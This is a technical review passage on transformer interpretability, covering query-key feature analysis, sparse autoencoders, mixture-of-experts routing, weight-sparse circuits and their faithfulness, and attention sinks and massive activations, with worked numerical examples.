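Contrastive covariance works on the QK circuit directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a feature and compare keys that match the query on it, $k_+$, with keys that don't, $k_-$:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top]-\mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top].$$

If the two sets of keys are otherwise alike, everything unrelated to the feature cancels out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys.

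In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, needed only one direction. In a harder task, the model was told which object was in each box and had to name the box with the jam. Heads used both the jam's position in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and the word "jam" itself, which took nine or ten. Swapping both parts between two boxes' keys moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

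The method needs no trained dictionary, but the analyst has to know which feature to look for. In the category task, swapping the directions shifted only part of the attention, so the heads must also use features that Lee and colleagues hadn't defined.

### Competition between positions and positional encoding

All of these expansions explain a single score, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions, because softmax normalizes across them. If one of ten positions has a scaled score of 5 and the others 0, it receives 94% of the attention. If another position then rises to 7, the first position's share falls to 12%, although its score and every feature product behind it are unchanged. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a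 time, so they could not have seen such rules and don't know how common they are.

Kamath and colleagues can list the feature products, including negative ones, at every position, but someone still has to search the list for the competitors that matter. ACC++ goes further by recomputing the softmax over all positions each time it removes a signal, but it does not identify what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

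Positional encoding causes a separate problem. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The score before scaling becomes

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top R_{s-t}\,W_K\,x_s,$$

where $R_{s-t}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The same two features can therefore interact differently at different distances, and the residual stream need not contain the positional information that causes the difference. Franco and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the rotations can be moved into the token vectors, which leaves one QK matrix per head. The distance still affects the score, but now through the vectors.

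Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of "Aunt Sally". If the text had mentioned several aunts, the model might need to select the most recent one, and the feature products in their account don't show how it would do so.

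## Feed-forward neurons, expert routing and sparse weights

An analyst who traces a circuit backwards through attention heads often arrives at a feed-forward layer, which wrote the signal that a head relies on. In many current language models, this layer computes

$$h=\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x,\qquad y=W_{\text{down}}h,$$

where $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Each entry of $h$ is a neuron. In an ordinary (dense) layer, every neuron processes every token and has weights to nearly every dimension of the residual stream. Many neurons are polysemantic, probably because of superposition, so the texts that activate a neuron rarely add up to one description.

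Researchers look for more readable units by adding sparsity, meaning most values are zero. They can make activations sparse by training a dictionary after the model is trained. A router leaves most of a layer's parameters unused at each token, and sparse training permanently sets most weights to zero.

### Small circuits of dense neurons

Dense neurons may be more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They kept the activations of a chosen set of units $C$, replaced all the others with their averages, and measured

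$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average value. Suppose the correct verb is "are" and the incorrect one is "is". If $m$ is 4 for the intact model, 0 for the averaged model and 3.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure is computed with only the circuit's units averaged, and should be close to zero.

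About 200 neurons were enough to reach nearly perfect values on both measures, roughly the same number of units as with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons treated the entries of the layer's output $y$ as the neurons. Using the entries of $h$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the nonlinear function makes features more likely to align with the entries of $h$, which $W_{\text{down}}$ then mixes. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with a relevance method that holds attention weights and normalisation constant.

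On questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This shows that an analyst can locate a computation without first training a dictionary. However, a small circuit for one task doesn't make its neurons readable in general, because each of them may do something else in other texts.

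### Dictionaries trained afterwards

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and separated four questions about whether SAEs work that the literature often runs together: whether the dictionary recovers the features that are really there, whether the descriptions of its features predict when they activate, whether the model uses those features, and whether they help with a practical task. A good result on one question implies little about the others.

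Researchers can answer the first question directly only with synthetic data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In one experiment with 128 known features, an SAE that kept the 20 largest activations recovered 98.4% of the features, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. Another method, which sets targets for how often features should activate, recovered 100% when the targets covered the true range of frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. With a real model, the analyst has to guess these settings. A feature can also fail to activate because a more specialised feature activates in its place, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent.

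Readable descriptions are also weak evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs received similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on models with randomised weights or on trained models, in at least several of the settings tested.

Interventions on features need care because an SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. If an analyst changes the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$ and inserts the decoded result, the edit also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding only the difference avoids this:

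$$h'=h+W_{\text{out}}(z'-z).$$

Even a clean edit that changes the answer may not show how the model normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed this for activation patching along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first records a concept but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is normally zero. Patching along the diagonal direction from a run with $(1,0)$ into a run with $(-1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$. This changes the output by activating the second entry, which the model doesn't normally use.

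For practical tasks, simpler methods often match or beat SAE features. On a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from differences between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same procedure on SAE features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In text classification, one study found that SAE features beat the model's last-token vector, but another found that the apparent advantage of SAE features shrank once classifiers without them could also combine information from all tokens.

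Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an ordinary probe to detect a known property and an ordinary activation direction to control the model's behavior. They consider an SAE more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, or want one set of features for many questions.

Transcoders replace a computation as well as describing a vector, so they also risk reproducing its outputs through different steps. Some attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these on a small network that computed known logical functions. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. For example, if a network computes B from A and then C from B, the graph may show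 C coming directly from A.

### Neurons inside experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has sparsity built in. For each token, a router scores the layer's $N$ feed-forward experts $E_i$, and the layer computes

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}g_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad g(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_rx).$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they sum to one. OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so it may need to represent fewer features and may be less likely to represent several of them on one neuron.

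Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for this effect in 12 models, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They then ranked the neurons by the difference in average activation,

$$a_j=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid \text{concept present}]-\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|,$$

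and trained a probe on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is a good candidate for being monosemantic.

Herbst and colleagues concluded that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic. Probes on a single neuron in an expert often came close to the best possible F1 score, while probes on a single neuron in a dense model did much worse. The advantage was smaller for Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, than for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. Probes also did better on OLMoE than on the dense OLMo-7B, which has a similar total size and seven times as many active parameters.

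However, the method favors the experts in several ways. For each concept, the team reported the best layer of a dense model but the best expert from any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, while a dense model of the same depth has only 16 candidates. If every candidate had a true score of 0.80 and independent measurement errors of about 0.03, the best of 16 would score about 0.85 on average and the best of 1,024 about 0.90, even though all the candidates were equally good.

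Sparser routing probably makes this bias worse. The team tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. An average OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, with about 156 in the test set. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test set would shrink to about 78 tokens, so the errors would be larger and the best score more inflated. Filtering can also unbalance the classes. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept is present has an F1 score of 0.95.

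The effect may still be real despite these problems. Experiments on toy models, which Herbst and colleagues cite, also found less superposition with sparser routing. The probing results show that most of the 58 concepts have a clean neuron somewhere among the experts, but they are much weaker evidence about a typical expert neuron. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into 64 groups of neurons and choose the best group, or compare average experts with average dense layers.

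### What an expert specialises in

Herbst and colleagues also treated each expert as a unit. They measured its contribution to the residual stream by $g_i(x)\|E_i(x)\|_2$, then had a language model describe the expert from the 20 passages with the largest contributions and the words the expert promoted. Most of the descriptions scored above 0.8 on new examples. One OLMoE expert closed LaTeX brackets, and a Qwen expert dealt with Iranian provinces, counties and districts. The team concluded that experts specialize in narrow tasks, not in broad subjects such as biology.

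Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by asking what makes the router select an expert. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection and had a language model describe them. They then sorted the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If they were spread at random over 50 equal clusters, the expected number would be

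$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx16.6.$$

The actual averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Some experts handled C preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices, and others handled medical conditions as well as electronic components. The averages are closer to the number expected by chance than to the one cluster expected of a single-subject expert, but that standard is demanding because a subject such as medicine could easily cover several clusters. The clusters probably also differ in size, which would lower the number expected by chance.

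Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such mixtures. First, features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, as with superposition in neurons. Second, training usually penalises the router for using experts unevenly. If a small batch contains mostly medical text, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading medical tokens over many experts.

RouterInterp uses a language model to turn up to 45 features per expert into one description. For each feature, this language model receives passages in which the expert was selected and others in which the feature was active but the expert was not selected. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the expert was selected in each of 100 passages, 15 where it was and 85 where it was not. The table shows average F1 scores.

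| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting selection | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| Tokens that most often reach the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages with the largest expert output (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| SAE features (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Showing the language model only passages that had reached the expert gave 0.417 on gpt-oss-20b, so the SAE features account for less than half of the gain over token statistics. Even the best descriptions are rough. In one version of the test, more than half of the passages assigned to an expert based on these descriptions had not been routed to it.

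The method of Herbst and colleagues scores much lower here than in their own test. Their test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67. It also drew its positive examples from passages where the expert was most active. Strong activations tend to show an expert's most prominent function, but the expert may serve a different function in a typical case where it is selected.

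The findings about neurons and routing are compatible, because the probes measured neurons after the router had chosen the expert, while RouterInterp explains the choice. Suppose a router sends both recipes and computer code to one expert, which has one neuron for spices and another for preprocessor directives. Each neuron is monosemantic even though the expert is polysemantic. Grouping unrelated subjects might help keep neurons monosemantic, because two features that rarely occur together are easy to tell apart.

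The two teams do disagree about whole experts, and Lasy and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions of 30 experts on sentences written to fit each description. The matching expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word, and in 80% of cases the router did not select it for sentences written for other experts. These tests show that the experts do what their descriptions say, but sentences written to fit a description can't reveal what else an expert does.

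A measure of how far each expert's vocabulary departs from the layer's average has a similar weakness. The departure was larger when words were grouped into 5,000 clusters than into 10, which Herbst and colleagues took as evidence of narrow specialisation. But merging clusters hides differences, so using more, smaller clusters tends to raise the measure for any expert.

### Experts shared across subjects

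A few experts may receive much of the routing weight in every subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divided the multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark into nine subject areas and compared the routing in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the representative layers it reported, between two and five experts ranked near the top in nearly every area. These "standing committees" received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The routers often sent them grammatical words and question words such as "which", and spread technical terms more widely.

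The size of these shares may depend heavily on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, so similar routing there would be unsurprising. Membership also depended on how many experts the model could use. When OLMoE used six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

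Blocking a committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the proportion of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. In more than a third of cases, the model gave no answer. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so blocking the committee seems to have disrupted the model's ability to answer the questions in general. Wang and colleagues did not block random experts, or others that the router used equally often, for comparison, so the experiment shows that the committee matters but not that it matters more than other heavily used experts.

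### Experts small enough to read

If large experts mix several functions, smaller ones might not. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron with its own router score:

$$E_i(x)=w^{\text{out}}_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x).$$

Each expert reads one direction and writes one direction. Researchers can translate the direction it writes into words by comparing it with the model's output vocabulary. The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest to each token, so an expert's position also indicates what it does.

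Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected 8,192 of these experts and found that about 15% were clear specialists, for example in European capitals or words such as "before" and "after". Another 8% turned one kind of word into another, 12% collected very common tokens and fragments, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. These results don't support their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction", since an expert's single output direction can have more than one meaning.

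The clear specialists affected the output as expected. Moving the router's position towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Rewriting the output direction of an expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 45.8% and left unrelated prompts unchanged. Blocking the time expert reduced the probability of time words by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. The comparison with a random expert is weak because the router uses only a dozen or so of a layer's 1,024 experts at each token, so a random expert would usually have been inactive already. The models had at most 84 million parameters, and the team trained them only on Wikipedia articles.

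Larger experiments have also used many small experts. Monet, for example, has about 262,000. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows, but note that efficient models usually have far fewer.

### Training with sparse weights

A router selects among experts, but almost all the weights within each expert are nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They started with dense matrices. After every optimisation step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

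The models learned to predict Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, the team gave every neuron and every channel (a single entry of an attention vector or the residual stream) an on-off switch. They held switched-off units at their average activation and trained the switches to minimise both the error on the task and the number of units left on. At the same error, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

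The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested lists. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token and averages a signal for opening brackets. A later head compares this average with a threshold. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the nesting. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but 0.02 in 100 tokens, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens.

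Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long nested lists would cause the model to make errors, and they did. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. The complete model and dense models of similar ability both failed on long lists. Such predictions support an explanation better than a small circuit does, because they could easily have been wrong.

The circuits are not fully isolated from the rest of the network. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections its four main components have. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and other parts that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. An analyst without a task in mind would have trouble finding the bracket circuit by following connections.

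### Bridges to dense models and the cost of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

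The team therefore tried to connect a new sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges" between the two. A bridge sits before every attention and feed-forward layer and converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the team also ran mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other at a bridge, and rewarded the sparse model when the mixture predicted the same text as the dense model.

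An analyst can then change a readable unit in the sparse model and pass the change through the bridge to the dense model. Changing the unit that distinguishes quotation marks made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a unit for lines that should end in a colon had a smaller effect. These examples show that the sparse units correspond to something in the dense model, but not that both models compute it in the same way.

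A cheaper approach starts from the trained weights of the dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB=\sum_i A_{:,i}B_{i,:}.$$

Each term reads a few input dimensions through a column of $A$ and writes to a few output dimensions through a row of $B$, so an analyst can remove it separately. The optimisation minimises the error on activations from a small sample of text, and one variant needs no text. When replacing one matrix, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of their data, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. The team applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and, after some fine-tuning, to all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small together. Having few connections makes a circuit easier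 to inspect, but an analyst still has to work out what each term means.

### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the finding of smaller circuits on two tasks with short English stories, and partly on a third. He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task with "he" and "she". The method can apparently assemble a circuit for a task that the model never learned.

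Some circuits for real tasks also differed from the model's own computation. In one, the attention head spread its weight evenly over all tokens, but in the full model it focused on the name. Pruning also changed what some units responded to.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but in the data Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model wasn't relying on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences.

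One cause is the final normalisation. Removing most units shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then magnifies what is left, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Holding the normalisation scale at its original value produced much larger circuits. This improved gender-matching results in one model but worsened them in another, so normalisation is only part of the problem.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which he thinks may give larger but more faithful circuits. Researchers who decompose weight matrices reported similar problems in reply to his post. When an analyst can remove many units at once, the effects of some removals may cancel out in the way the task requires. They suggest removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the unused units, so that a circuit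 can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

### Explaining single weights

Circuits show what a weight does for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can explain when a single feed-forward weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

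To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

CE is the prediction loss with the weight intact ($\mathrm{CE}_0$), removed everywhere ($\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$), or kept only where the rule applies ($\mathrm{CE}_f$). If the rule is good, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should also recover little of the damage, so the final score is the smaller of $\text{recovery}(f)$ and $1-\text{recovery}(\text{not }f)$. If a rule recovers 90% of the damage and its opposite recovers 20%, the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens. The strictest test required the average score on ten new samples of text to be reliably high.

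| Model | Passed on the original text (%) | Passed on new text (%) | Passed the strictest test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. The percentages cover only nonzero weights, and about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. Out of 1,000 weights, the sparse model would therefore have about 20 nonzero ones, of which two could be explained. The dense model would have about 15 explained weights and 985 unexplained ones.

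Some of the gap may come from the size of each weight's effect. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes its predictions very little, which makes any rule hard to verify. Sparse models have more weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those passed the strictest test.

The rules mostly describe the current token or its immediate neighbours. They can't easily express that a phrase refers to a person or that the text is inside an unfinished string, so some weights may fail only because the rules are too simple. A weight that passes is still only partly explained. In Gao and colleagues' model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, which matter for numbers of different lengths, but the rules don't describe how the neuron's output affects the rest of the network.

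## Attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens

Averages over a transformer's attention weights or activations often reflect a few tokens that carry little content. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. Massive activations are extremely large values that occur at a few tokens, in only a few dimensions of the residual stream, and can dominate a vector's normalisation. In language models, both usually occur at the first token and sometimes at full stops or line breaks. BERT's separator token was an early example of a sink.

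In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model with 15 billion parameters directed an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token, and 83% in one layer. A heat map that averages attention across the heads of such a model will mostly show the first token.

Massive activations distort statistics in a similar way. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 entries of about 1, and one token's vector also has an entry of 1,000. That single entry makes up a fifth of the total squared length of all the vectors. It would count as much as 244 ordinary tokens in the squared error of a sparse autoencoder.

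### Why softmax gives idle heads a sink

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head must distribute its full attention weight even when no token matches its query. Spreading the weight evenly would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, and this average is rarely zero. If the head instead attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing. The first token suits this role in a language model because it is the only one every position can attend to.

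Suppose the first token in a 100-token text has a value of zero and a scaled score of 7. A matching token, if there is one, scores 11, and every other token scores 0.

| | Weight on the first token | Weight on the match | Weight on all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 0.92 | | 0.08 |
| Match present | 0.02 | 0.98 | less than 0.01 |

The first token works as a threshold that a match has to exceed. Some models build in such a threshold by adding a learned term $\exp(b)$ to the denominator of the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary attention by a gate,

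$$g=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_s\exp(e_s)-b\Big),$$

where $e_s$ is the score of position $s$. A token with a value of zero and a constant score of $b$ has the same effect. In the example, the gate is 0.08 without a match and 0.98 with one.

For this to work, the sink's value has to be small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that if a head gives a sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value $v$ satisfies

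$$\|v\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. They also trained a single head to output zero for some random inputs and to copy the others. In every run it learned a sink with a value close to zero, although it could in principle have made several larger values cancel out. This fits the earlier finding that BERT's separator token combines large attention weights with short vectors.

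### From spike to sink

Softmax explains why a sink is useful, but not how a model reliably recognises the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama and Qwen models do this.

It begins in one or two feed-forward layers near the input. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears in the second of 32 layers. For a few output dimensions $k$, this layer approximately computes

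$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is its normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the input's component along $s$ makes the output four times as large. The spike dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they grow together and keep almost constant proportions.

Whether a token produces a spike depends far more on its position than on its identity. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards $s$. Much the same can happen to full stops and line breaks, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

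The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle of the network, because the layers there change the spike dimensions by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Each of these layers reads the stream after root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm). The table shows the effect of RMSNorm on two four-dimensional vectors that share a spike but otherwise differ.

| | Before normalisation | Root mean square | After normalisation |
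|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | (1000, 1, −1, 2) | 500.0 | (2.000, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004) |
| Second vector | (1000, −2, 1, 1) | 500.0 | (2.000, −0.004, 0.002, 0.002) |

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99999 with the spike included and −0.17 with it removed. The information that distinguishes the two tokens is still present, but in entries about a thousandth the size of the largest, and the next layer effectively receives a constant.

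A head multiplies this near-constant vector by its key matrix, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text. If the head's queries usually match that key better than ordinary keys, the token becomes a sink for that head. Other heads have queries that match ordinary keys better, so they attend according to content. Near the output, one or more layers cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign.

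### Changing the design

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one element at a time to find out which parts of the design cause the two phenomena. The sink ratio in the table reflects how many heads concentrate their attention on the first token. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
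|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Layer outputs also normalised | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Layer outputs normalised, inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a tanh on each entry | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3 | 1,884 |
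| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |

The three changes to normalisation shrink the largest activation by a factor of between 7 and 41, but the sinks remain. A tanh on each entry limits large values but can't shrink the other entries of the same vector, so it can't turn a spike into a constant. Models with this design still used the first token as a sink, but Sun and colleagues did not identify how. A model with only attention layers also developed sinks and moderate spikes, so the amplifying feed-forward layer is not essential either.

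Small heads may have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. The result for eight-dimensional heads is ambiguous by itself, because those models also predicted worse. But with the total number of dimensions held constant and divided among fewer, larger heads, the sink ratio rose from 11.0% with 8 dimensions per head to 52.1% with 256.

The gates provide the best evidence about what sinks are for. Qiu and colleagues had introduced them as a change to the attention output $Y$,

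$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $X$ is the normalised vector at the current position and $W_\theta$ is learned. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds nothing, wherever it attends. In their 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity also fell, from 6.03 to 5.76.

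Less flexible gates left more attention on the first token. A gate that could only vary between 0.5 and 1, and so could never switch a head off, left 45.1% there. Sharing one set of gate values among all heads left 30.1%. A gate on the values, which depends on the attended token rather than the query token, left 29.7%, even though it reduced the largest activation to 125. A head apparently stops using a sink only when there is another way to switch it off for a particular query.

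Gating also helped when Qiu and colleagues extended the models to texts longer than those in training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before this extension, the two had scored almost the same, so sinks did little harm within the trained length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence is far from covering the lengths and architectures that companies now deploy.

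### Gradient sinks, gating channels and emergence layers

The forward computation leaves a puzzle about training. Normalisation removes the size of a vector before any layer reads it, so an activation of 4,000 seems to offer little that an activation of 400 wouldn't. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in the backward pass. With $L$ as the training loss and $y_t$ as a head's output at position $t$, the gradient that reaches the value at position $s$ is

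$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}.$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, it receives half of each of their gradients. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm divides gradients by roughly the root mean square of its input, so a vector with a root mean square of 500 passes back a gradient about 500 times smaller than a vector with a root mean square of 1. On this account, sinks cause the spikes, which the model develops because they keep gradients stable.

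The team tested this by replacing each value $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v,$$

which weakens the gradient through short values, such as those of sinks. The constant $C$ is learned. The change also shortens the values themselves, so a control version altered only the gradients and left the forward computation as it was. In models with 300 million parameters, both versions kept most of the sinks but strongly reduced the massive activations. The control is convincing evidence that gradients contribute to the spikes, since nothing else differed.

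One of Sun and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account, in which fewer sinks should mean less gradient to offset and therefore smaller spikes. When they computed the training loss only on later positions, the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but the largest activation grew tenfold. The comparison is not decisive, because the sink ratio does not measure total attention and the team did not report gradients. The success of gating doesn't settle the question either, because *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that a gate on the attention output also weakens the gradients that pass through sinks.

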